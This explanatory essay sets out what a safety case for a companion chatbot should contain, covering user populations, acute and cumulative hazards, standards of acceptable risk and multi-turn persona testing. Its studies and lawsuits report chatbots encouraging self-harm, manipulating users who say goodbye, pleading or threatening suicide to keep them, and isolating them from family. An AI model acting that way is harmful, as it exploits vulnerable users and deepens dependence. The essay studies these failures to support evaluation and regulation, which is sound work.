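# What a credible safety argument for a companion chatbot should contain

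## What a companion app is and what a safety case is

A companion app is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell apps for that purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, but a general chatbot such as ChatGPT also counts while someone uses it that way. A safety case is a document in which the maker of a product argues, with evidence, that the product is safe enough for stated uses. Engineers developed safety cases for nuclear plants and other dangerous installations, and regulators have recently begun to demand similar explanations from companion-app providers.

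### Companion apps and their users

Companion apps run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. The app adds a persona, which is a description of a character with a name, a temperament and perhaps a shared past, and the model receives it before every conversation. Most apps also have a memory, which stores facts and summaries from earlier conversations and feeds the relevant ones back to the model, so the character can ask on Thursday about the job interview the user mentioned on Monday. The character is available at any hour. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a study of young people in the UK, reports that this constant, non-judgemental presence can comfort people who might otherwise lack support, but it also cites research warning of emotional dependency and distorted ideas of what a relationship is.

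Providers earn money from subscriptions, advertising and paid extras, so a user who keeps coming back is worth more to them than one who leaves. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), lists the design features that researchers associate with emotional harm: flattery and easy agreement, human-like styling, techniques that prolong a conversation, and weak ways of ending one. The report also notes that there is little evidence so far that any of these features causes harm across a whole population. But several plausibly bring users back, so a provider may have to defend the safety of features it profits from.

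Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company vary considerably with the question asked. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the same survey, 10% of adults said they use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). One in five adults under 30 say they get emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Among US teenagers, Pew found that 12% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation (reported in Silberling, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 2026).

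British figures are similar. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, in August and September 2026. Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those chatbot users, 9% did so for company or someone to talk to, which is about 7% of children online.

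Other surveys give far higher numbers. JCOTS cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which about a third of respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. A 2025 survey by the US charity Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. Trying a companion once is a much weaker condition than using a chatbot for support, and none of these surveys measures harm. A provider that wants to describe its own users would do better to study them than to use a national percentage.

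Much of this use probably takes place on general chatbots. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults use ChatGPT, while roughly one in ten or fewer use Character.AI. In a plausible invented example from Children of the Digital Age, a pupil gets help with a maths problem, then asks the same chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to them, and the conversation turns to feeling left out. The pupil never chose a companion product. JCOTS concludes that a legal line between companions and chatbots "used for companionship" has little meaning for policy, since the risks come from the underlying technology and the design. An assessor can still learn something from a product's label about who is likely to use it and in what frame of mind, but cannot rely on the label to determine which hazards the provider has to consider.

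One death did much to raise public concern about these products. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI with a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Her complaint alleged that the companion drew him into an emotionally dependent and at times sexualised relationship and did not respond adequately when he spoke of self-harm, according to Levine (2026), in *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) also reports the allegation that the chatbot encouraged him to take his own life. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed, without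 deciding what caused Setzer's death, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output is protected speech, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains. The parties then settled, and Conway dismissed the case in January 2026, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The terms are confidential, and Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, notes that the filings contain no admission of liability. In June 2026 Levine still listed the case as settled, with suits by other families and by the states of Kentucky and Pennsylvania under way.

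### The safety case

In several industries, operators must explain in a written safety case why a system is safe before anyone is harmed, rather than in a lawsuit afterward. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the usual definition of a safety case, from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment.

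The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Habli and colleagues trace how the practice spread to other industries after later disasters. Offshore oil and gas adopted it after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, the railways after the 1987 King's Cross fire and the 1988 Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Previously, companies generally satisfied regulators by following design rules, but critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail. With a safety case, the regulator sets the goal and the company, which knows its plant best, has to show how it meets that goal. It is hard to prove that this prevents accidents, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases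 because they looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the risk of this event is below this level". The claim holds only in a stated context, which specifies the product version, the users and the safeguards switched on. Evidence includes test results, field data and studies. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by splitting the claim into sub-claims small enough to test. Engineers often draw it as a tree. Defeaters are facts or doubts that would break a step of the argument if they were true. A careful author looks for them because the burden of proof lies with the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

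### A fragment for an example app

Suppose a provider runs a companion app with 2 million monthly users, who hold 60 million conversations a month, or about one a day each. The app has memory across conversations and an adults-only rating. Its size is realistic. Novi, a companion service that Ofcom is investigating, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), and Character.AI reports more than 20 million.

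One branch of the provider's safety case might cover crisis conversations, in which the user shows signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis or similar acute danger. All the figures below are made up.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | Adults using the current version of the example app in English |
| Claim | In at most 1 in 10,000 crisis conversations does the user see a reply that encourages self-harm |
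| Sub-claim 1 | The model produces such a reply in at most 1 in 500 crisis conversations |
| Evidence for sub-claim 1 | Testers ran 20,000 simulated crisis conversations and found such a reply in 24 of them: 0.12%, and with 95% confidence no more than 0.17% |
| Sub-claim 2 | A filter that checks each reply before it appears on screen stops at least 95% of such replies |
| Evidence for sub-claim 2 | Clinicians wrote 2,000 harmful replies, and the filter stopped 1,930: 96.5%, and with 95% confidence at least 95.7% |
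| Defeater | The clinicians wrote blunt replies, whereas the model's own harmful replies tend to come late in long conversations and to be affectionate and oblique, so the filter may miss many more of them |

The argument multiplies two failure rates. If the model fails in 1 conversation in 500, with one harmful reply each time, and the filter lets 1 in 20 of those replies through, users see a harmful reply in 1 conversation in 10,000. Each piece of evidence is sound within its scope. The weak point is the assumption that the filter works as well on the model's real failures as on the clinicians' examples. If it stops only 60% of the real ones, the rate rises to 8 in 10,000, eight times the limit.

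The provider can test this by running the filter on the 24 harmful replies that the model itself produced. Even if the filter stopped all 24, that would show, at 95% confidence, only that it catches at least 88% of such replies. To support a catch rate of 95%, the provider would need the filter to stop 59 out of 59, and at the observed failure rate it would have to simulate about 49,000 conversations to collect that many. The provider can therefore use the defeater to work out what to do next and roughly how much testing that requires, which it could not do from a bare statement that "the filter is 96.5% effective". A complete safety case would also need branches on who the users are, what else can go wrong, how the app affects people over time, and how the provider would notice failure and act on it.

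Companies already produce several documents that resemble a safety case. A compliance checklist records that the provider took certain steps, such as displaying a helpline number when a user mentions suicide, but not whether the number helps anyone. A risk assessment lists hazards, rates the likelihood and severity of each, and names the measures against them. A safety case often builds on a risk assessment, but the assessment can rate a risk as "low" without giving the reasoning an outsider would need to dispute the rating.

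Model developers usually publish a system card with each release, describing how the model behaved in tests. A companion-app provider may license that model from another company and then add a persona and a memory, which the card may not cover even though they make the product a companion. A transparency report gives counts for a past period, such as conversations flagged or accounts closed. A fall in flagged conversations could mean that there were fewer crises or that the detector got worse. These documents can all supply evidence for a safety case. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must also explain why that evidence provides sufficient assurance, and it must conclude that the system is safe enough, not just that the company followed a procedure.

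### From catastrophe to everyday harm

Developers of self-driving cars already used safety cases when researchers proposed them in 2024 for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote one of the main proposals. They focus on catastrophic risk, such as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their illustrative sketch relies on what they call an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because tests show that it lacks the necessary capabilities. In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more.

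Habli and colleagues, most of them safety engineers at the University of York, regard this work as essential but incomplete. They write that it deals almost exclusively with large-scale risks and examines a model's capabilities apart from any setting, which leaves major gaps around immediate harm to individuals. The risks of companion apps fall within those gaps. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases could address other risks, but much of the reasoning has to change.

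An inability argument is useless here because any chatbot that can comfort a distressed person can also say something terrible to one. The provider has to argue instead about how often that happens and what stops it. The provider can measure failure rates across 60 million conversations a month, which makes this easier in one respect than arguing about a catastrophe that has never occurred and whose frequency nobody can observe.

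Psychological harm, however, is harder to see. A reply that encourages self-harm is visible in the transcript, but emotional dependence (reliance that the user finds hard to reduce and that damages other parts of life) can develop over months of individually unobjectionable replies. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* describes vulnerabilities that emerge from the interaction itself, so a provider cannot protect vulnerable users simply by identifying them at sign-up. The same app may also relieve one user's loneliness and deepen another's, so the average outcome across all users can look harmless even when a minority does badly.

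Even a low failure rate can also affect many people when an app has many users. In October 2025, JURIST reports, OpenAI disclosed that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 0.15%, discuss suicide with it each week. The same share of the example app's users would be 3,000 people a week. The true number could be lower, since not every monthly user opens the app each week, or higher, since a companion app may attract more people in distress. If each of the 3,000 has one crisis conversation a week, there will be 156,000 a year. If the companion encourages self-harm in 1 in 10,000 of those conversations, the most the provider's claim allows, about 16 users a year will read such a message. If the defeater is true, about 125 will. Neither outcome would reach a threshold of 1,000 deaths in a single event, so the provider has to set and defend its own limit.

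## What the provider should claim, about which users and which harms

The provider of a companion app should claim that the app is acceptably safe for the users and uses it has described, until a stated review date. This claim rests on six premises, and it no longer follows if any of them is false or missing.

| Premise | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| P1. The provider has truly described the users and uses | The evidence concerns healthy adults, while children and people in crisis also use the app |
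| P2. The hazard list is complete enough | Testers look hard for self-harm encouragement and never look for reinforced delusions |
| P3. Harmful behaviour is rare in realistic use | A filter that stops 95% of harmful replies still lets through 50,000 of every million |
| P4. Effects on users stay within stated limits | Every reply passes inspection, but some users lose sleep and friends over several months |
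| P5. Safeguards catch most of what remains | A model that fails in 1 crisis conversation in 500 fails 312 times in the example app's 156,000 a year, and users see every failure |
| P6. Monitoring would reveal failure in time and the provider would act | The evidence describes the app on the day of the tests, and nobody notices when a new model makes it false |

A provider can partly make up for a weak P3 with a strong P5, because a better filter compensates for a model that fails more often. It cannot do the same for a weak P1 or P2, because those determine which users and harms the testers examine. The review date matters because companion apps change quickly. A provider might schedule the review six months ahead and hold it sooner if the app gets a new model, gets a longer memory or begins to attract different users.

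### The people who actually come

P1 requires an accurate description of who uses the app, including people the provider would rather turn away. An adults-only rating shows only whom the provider wants as customers. If 3% of the example app's 2 million users are under 18, a safety argument about adults leaves out 60,000 children.

The description should also include people in crisis. *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on crisis conversations, cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users (0.07%) may show signs of psychosis or mania. The same share of the example app's users would be 1,400 people. A report by a Sciences Po law clinic and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticises EU law for overlooking temporary vulnerabilities such as loneliness, although companion apps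 target lonely people.

P1 also has to cover foreseeable uses that the terms of service forbid. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI. In its answer, quoted by TechSpot, the company attributed the harm wholly or partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" and pointed out that its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. In the same filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A court may weigh these points when it decides who is liable. In a safety argument, the second undermines the claim that the use was unforeseeable, because a company that has prepared a response to suicidal users has foreseen them. A clause in the terms of service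 is a safeguard, probably a weak one, and belongs under P5, where the provider has to measure how many people it deters.

A provider could treat a use as foreseeable if it has already happened in the provider's own app, in a competitor's app or in a published incident. That test covers a person in distress who presents a question about suicide as fiction. It also covers a researcher who spends days getting the app to give a harmful reply, but the researcher is unlikely to come to harm, so the provider can record that use and give it little weight.

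The makers of general chatbots need the same test, because romance is a foreseeable use of their products. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had romantic relationships with AI companions. Six of the 16 had chosen general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

### Acute hazards

A hazard is a state of the product or the conversation that can lead to harm. Acute hazards can do serious damage in one conversation. Every provider's list of hazards should include at least encouragement of self-harm, sexual content with minors and reinforcement of delusions.

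A reply can encourage self-harm by supplying a method, approving a plan or talking the user out of seeking help. The California committee lists 18 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which someone has alleged that a chatbot contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence. In three of them, the character allegedly described death as a way for it and the user to be together. The example app's filter might miss affectionate messages like these. The provider should also distinguish between suicidal thoughts, intent, preparation, an attempt, and self-injury without suicidal intent, as *SAFE-Teen* (2026) does in its criteria for chatbots that talk to adolescents.

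Sexual content can reach minors when the app mistakes a child for an adult, even if the child doesn't ask for it. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study complained that her companion turned every topic to sex and carried on after she objected. A safeguard that reacts only to sexual requests would not prevent this. BEUC's report warns that human-like design can make people, especially children, more susceptible to grooming. The hazard can also come from the provider's own rules rather than a malfunction. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

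*Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes how delusions can grow through a feedback loop. A user puts forward a strange belief, and the model, which tends to agree, supports it. The user then writes with more conviction, and the model bases its next reply on a conversation in which the belief already looks settled. In a companion app, memory can carry the belief into the next day's conversation. The paper predicts the greatest risk among people already prone to mental illness, with subtler effects in the wider population. The harm comes when the user acts on the belief or stops listening to people who question it.

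### Cumulative hazards

Cumulative hazards build up over many conversations. They include emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people and manipulation at the moment of leaving.

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, gives an example of how dependence can develop. A companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and promises always to be there. After some months, the child may have few other ways of coping with a bad day. Some companions also present themselves as needing care. When a student in Chen and Hiniker's study mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Knox and colleagues add that these relationships have no natural end, such as someone moving away or dying, so the user has to end them. Some Replika users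 report guilt at "abandoning" a character.

Users can withdraw from other people simply because the app takes up time they would have spent with them. A companion can also criticize other people. One participant's companion told her that her parents might not understand how much a concert meant to her. Another participant's companion sent her notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with "a person and not me". Withdrawal also makes the acute hazards worse, because an isolated user has fewer people who might notice a crisis.

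### Manipulation at the moment of leaving

Providers can observe this hazard more easily than the other cumulative ones, because many users say goodbye before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations in three sets of real chatbot data, and in more than half of the longest conversations. They then had a language model play the user in six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, the model exchanged four messages with a character and said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged the character's reply.

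PolyBuzz answered the goodbye manipulatively in 59% of trials, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish, and including it brings the average down to 31%. The researchers sorted the replies into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
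- implying that the user's departure will hurt the character
- pressing the user with questions
- hinting at something the user will miss
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics by having 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed 16 seconds. When the chatbot instead hinted that it had one more thing to tell them, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed 98 seconds. The other four tactics had smaller effects, but all of them kept people longer than the neutral reply. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages across all the tactics. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample the researchers read, three-quarters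 of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the app. Needy or coercive replies made them much more likely to want to quit, but the hint had no more effect than a neutral goodbye. A provider that relied on complaints and cancellations would probably miss the tactic that keeps people longest.

The participants were paid, their conversations were short, and an extra minute of chat is not an injury. It is reasonable to infer that repeated delays make users lose sleep or teach them that leaving is unkind, but the study did not test this. But if 11.5% of the example app's 60 million monthly conversations included a farewell and 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, users would receive about 2.6 million manipulative replies a month. The researchers do not know whether companies design these replies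 or whether they emerge from training, but a provider should list the hazard either way.

### Is the list complete enough?

No provider can prove that it has thought of every hazard. It can show that people who searched for omissions eventually stopped finding them.

The search should start with the record of past incidents. Of the 18 cases on the California committee's list, 13 fit at least one of the six hazards above. In the other five, which include the shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, a chatbot allegedly helped with or encouraged violence or threats against other people. The six-item list therefore fails the test and needs a seventh hazard to cover these cases.

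Published classifications reveal further gaps. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) includes verbal abuse of the user and privacy violations, and *SAFE-Teen* covers eating disorders, substance abuse and signs that someone else is abusing the child. Knox and colleagues analyse what happens when a company shuts down a product that users are attached to, a hazard the provider itself creates. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) bases its simulations on documented cases and sorts 51,693 harmful responses into 15 failure patterns. For each of these categories, the provider should point to the matching entry on its own list or explain why the category does not apply.

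Users' own accounts are another check. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums about AI risks and chatbot addiction. Relapse and recovery was among the largest of their 14 themes, which suggests that a provider should look at what happens when people try to quit as well as what they experience while using the app.

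A provider can use a stopping rule for this search. Reviewers who have not seen the hazard list read a random sample of complaints and conversations and write down every problem they find. If 300 in a row contain no hazard missing from the list, the provider can stop and say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of complaints and conversations contain an unlisted hazard. A hazard too rare to appear in the sample may still be deadly. The check against incidents, including those at rival companies, partly makes up for this.

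### What "safe enough" means

The claim that an app is "acceptably safe" needs a standard, and there are at least four to choose from.

The simplest limit is an absolute one, such as the example app's 1 in 10,000 crisis conversations. Testers can check whether the app meets it, but someone has to justify the number.

The provider could instead claim that users are no worse off than they would be without the app. This standard suits loneliness, because a user who is lonely now may have been lonelier before using the app. But the provider needs a comparison group to show this, and evidence that users are satisfied is not a substitute. The standard also allows avoidable harm, because an app that comforts people a great deal and manipulates them a little could still leave them better off overall.

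Comparing a chatbot with rival products is easy but provides little evidence of safety. Replika's 31% rate of manipulative farewells is below the average for the five apps that used them, so Replika would pass such a comparison.

The fourth standard, from British safety law, requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The example app's limit permits about 16 messages a year that encourage self-harm. Suppose a second filter would halve that number for $200,000 a year. The filter would cost 10 cents a year per monthly user, or $25,000 for each person spared such a message, and the provider would struggle to call that disproportionate when the risk is suicide. This standard's weakness is that the provider usually supplies the cost estimates and can exaggerate them.

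Knox and colleagues combine two of these ideas by defining a companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A provider could build on this definition by setting absolute limits for acute hazards, where a single conversation can be fatal and testers can count failures. For cumulative effects, it could compare how users fare with how they would fare without the app. In both cases, it should also adopt every practicable safeguard. Other apps would then matter mainly as evidence of which safeguards are practicable. For example, Flourish produced no manipulative farewells, so providers whose apps produce them need to justify it.

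It is harder to decide whether benefits to some users may offset harm to others. Regulators accept this trade in medicine when they approve drugs that help most patients but seriously injure a few. Some users credit companion apps with easing their suicidal thoughts, so a regulator that ignored benefits could close an app and leave those people worse off. But if 95% of users improve by 1 point on a loneliness scale and 5% get worse by 10 points, the average still improves by 0.45 points, while 100,000 of the example app's users become much lonelier without having agreed to be harmed for the benefit of others.

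A provider should count a benefit only against risks that it cannot remove without losing the benefit. Some users may become too attached to any companion warm enough to be comforting, and a provider can reasonably argue that the comfort justifies a small remaining risk of such attachment. That argument does not justify a character that pleads with users not to leave, because the comfort does not depend on the pleading. The provider should also report results separately for the groups most likely to do badly, so that readers can see who bears the risk.

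### Attachment and emotional dependence

Attachment counts as emotional dependence only when it is both hard to reduce and damaging to the rest of the user's life. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly regard affection for an AI as unproblematic in itself. They call it overreliance when use becomes compulsive, crowds out other relationships or weakens the user's own judgement. They record harm separately to test how often it accompanies overreliance.

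Suppose a widower talks to his companion chatbot for three hours a day and says it helps. That is a lot of time, but neither the time nor his affection for the chatbot shows that he is dependent. It matters what the conversations replaced and whether he can skip a day without much distress. He has probably lost something if he gave up his choir and stopped answering his daughter's calls, but he may have lost nothing if he used to spend his evenings alone in front of the television. His own opinion is evidence, but people can misjudge a habit that comforts them. On these facts, he is attached, and a provider that cut him off after an hour might do him more harm than good. The provider could reasonably ask him from time to time how he is sleeping and whom he has seen.

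A 15-year-old who has posed as an adult may be no more attached than the widower, but the provider's evidence comes from adults. *SAFE-Teen* notes that nobody yet knows how common attachment to AI companions is among adolescents or what effect it has. The provider therefore cannot claim that the effects on her stay within its limits, whether or not she is dependent. It has to reliably keep her out or make a separate argument for users of her age. She may also encounter sexual content in her first conversation, before any dependence could develop.

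When a bot pleads with a user not to log off, the assessor can judge the product without knowing that user's state of mind. He may laugh and close the app, but the same reply will go to people who find it harder to leave. In the most extreme case in Chen and Hiniker's study, a companion threatened suicide when a young woman tried to end the relationship, and she was afterwards afraid to try another. Another user had created that character, basing it on a mentally ill figure from a book, but the provider is still responsible because it built the product that lets users create and share characters. Some adults enjoy stormy fiction, and a provider could allow it if the character drops the role as soon as the user says he is leaving.

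### Can a provider measure dependence?

A provider may object that dependence is too vague to support any claim, and Nguyen and colleagues partly agree. They write that when someone relies on an AI for facts, researchers can say the reliance went too far if the person accepted a wrong answer. That test doesn't work for comfort, which has no wrong answer. Any cut-off in hours would be arbitrary and would count the widower as dependent.

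They respond by looking for particular behaviours instead of setting a threshold of intensity. From 44 earlier studies they derived 14 signs that a reader can find in a conversation, such as a user letting the AI decide whether their feelings are justified, or claiming that only the AI can meet their needs. Five annotators applied these to 114 Character.AI and Replika transcripts donated by 110 adults. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a median score of 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts and evidence of harm in 10.5%, so a single sign is weak evidence that a user is being harmed. The researchers also judged language models satisfactory at detecting 12 of the 14 signs.

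This answers the charge of vagueness, but it does not yet give a provider a usable measure of dependence. The most common signs were treating the AI as a genuine companion and telling it about one's private life, which the widower does every evening. Compulsive return, which is much closer to dependence, appeared only once in the collection. The models never detected it, nor did they detect users who said they no longer needed to talk to anyone else. Many of the transcripts were also too short to show a habit forming over months. Half the histories with usable dates covered less than a day. Transcripts also miss most of the damage to a user's life, because it happens outside the conversation.

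Providers have better data. They can see when someone deletes the app and reinstalls it the same week, or says goodnight and is still typing at 3 a.m. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) recommends flagging escalations in the time people spend. Providers can also ask users. The example app's provider might claim that in a quarterly survey of randomly chosen users, no more than 1% report both that they have tried and failed to cut down and that the app has harmed their sleep, work or relationships. That claim follows the two-part definition, and a survey could prove it false. It would still permit 20,000 dependent users, so the provider would have to justify the 1% limit. The provider would also have to follow up with people who did not answer, since the heaviest users may be the least willing to discuss their use.

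## Tests of what the app says in realistic conversations

P3 is the claim that harmful behaviour is rare in realistic use. A provider usually supports it with multi-turn tests, in which one language model plays a user over many messages and another grades the app's replies. Testers can produce thousands of conversations this way without exposing anyone to harm. The results support P3 only if the invented conversations resemble real ones and the grader detects harmful behaviour.

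### How a multi-turn test works

The tester starts with a persona, which describes an invented user's age, circumstances, way of writing and hidden risk. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) drew 30 personas from 40 documented cases, and a clinically trained co-author checked that they were plausible. A language model is given the persona and writes the user's messages one at a time, each in response to the app's last message.

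The tester also scripts an escalation. In a test of the example app, the persona might be a widow who first complains that she sleeps badly. A few messages later she writes that her daughter would manage without her, and towards the end she says she has chosen a date. The script fixes the order of these disclosures, but the simulating model words them to fit the conversation. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* takes the order from clinical models of how a condition develops. Its suicidal personas first feel hopeless, then develop a wish to die that outweighs their ties to other people, and finally become able to act on it. Testers run each script many times, because a model can answer the same message differently each time.

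The grader labels each reply using a rubric, a list of defined behaviours. It should also receive the conversation so far. The grader in *Simulating Psychological Risks* had a description of the scenario but not the earlier messages, so it could easily miss a reply that was harmful only because of something the user had written earlier.

Finally, clinicians label a sample of replies without seeing the grader's labels, and the tester measures how well the two agree. In *Lost in Delusion*, agreement between the grader and human annotators was 0.72 to 0.82 on measures of safety but only 0.31 to 0.55 on measures of empathy, where 1 is perfect agreement. A provider could use that grader to look for dangerous replies, but not to show that its app responds with empathy.

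### Why single messages miss slow escalation

Many evaluations still send the chatbot a single message with an obvious sign of distress and grade its reply, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). But some risks become visible only when a reader combines several signs. The review mentions a test in which a user has lost a job and asks about tall bridges. Neither detail is alarming alone, and in a real conversation the two may come twenty minutes apart.

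Replies can also get worse as a conversation goes on. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes chatbots that gradually start to reassure users too much or act like a clinician, even though no single reply stands out as bad. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves medically. The first reply was safe in 2,915 of 4,000 conversations, but in 61.4% of those, the model gave unsafe guidance within the next two replies.

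*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) reports the same pattern in a human tester's open-ended conversations with five popular therapist characters on Character.AI. The characters at first discouraged the tester from abruptly stopping antidepressants, but two eventually supplied a personal plan for coming off the drug, and one encouraged the tester to disregard a doctor's advice.

Even without any drift, a long conversation gives the app more chances to fail. If each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of encouraging self-harm, a conversation with 20 replies has about a 1 in 500 chance of including at least one that does. A provider that used the single-reply rate as the rate for these conversations would understate the risk about twentyfold.

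Single-message tests are still useful for finding models that fail immediately. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models that did well on single messages tended to do well in conversations too, but one model ranked third on single messages and eighth in conversations.

### Crisis conversations on companion apps and general chatbots

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared two companion apps with four general chatbots. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator. They wrote six personas, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, each in one version with suicidal thoughts but no plan and another with an explicit plan. They ran ten 20-turn conversations for each version on every product's public interface, with a full set for each of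 three characters on Character.AI, for a total of 960 conversations.

The grader could flag nine harmful behaviours, from replacing human contact to supplying a method of suicide. The table shows how often a conversation contained at least five flags.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
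| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Some of these flags mark fairly mild failures, and even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations. A narrower figure is closer to the example app's claim about encouraging self-harm. In 170 of the 240 companion-app conversations with an explicit plan (70.8%), the app glorified or normalised suicide, helped the plan along or gave information about methods. When the widow said she was about to take an overdose, Replika's reply included "Rest when you're ready".

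The example app's provider claims that its model encourages self-harm in at most 1 in 500 crisis conversations, about 350 times lower than the rate Liao and colleagues found. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Liao and colleagues chose severe cases and did not sample ordinary users in distress. But a provider whose claim differs this much from published results should explain what its app does differently.

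Recognising a crisis did not make the replies safe. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still received five or more flags in 82.5% of them. A provider therefore cannot support P3 merely by showing that its model recognises distress.

### Other hazards give other rankings

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika on a wider range of hazards. Its nine simulated users, or personas, had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the misogynistic beliefs of the online "incel" community. Each persona first had 40 exchanges to get to know its companion, because a companion app may behave differently once it has a history with the user. The personas then went through 25 risky scenarios. A separate model scored how well each simulated message fitted the persona and had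 the simulator rewrite weak ones.

The grader judged 15.2% of 1,674 Replika replies harmful. The rate was 62.5% when personas with an eating disorder talked about making up for having eaten, and 56.2% when personas with post-traumatic stress talked about drinking or drugs. Most harmful replies were warm. When one persona planned to go a whole day without food, Replika promised to help her stick to the plan. When a persona stated a dangerous intention and Replika supported or mirrored it, 71.8% of the replies were harmful. Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI and found that 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful.

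Replika produced no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, which seems to contradict the Singapore results. The published percentages imply that this scenario had only about 32 replies, so finding no harmful ones would be compatible with a true harmful-reply rate of up to 9%. The two teams also used different rubrics, personas and account settings, and Replika may have changed between the tests. A provider that cited only the more favourable study would give a badly misleading picture of the app.

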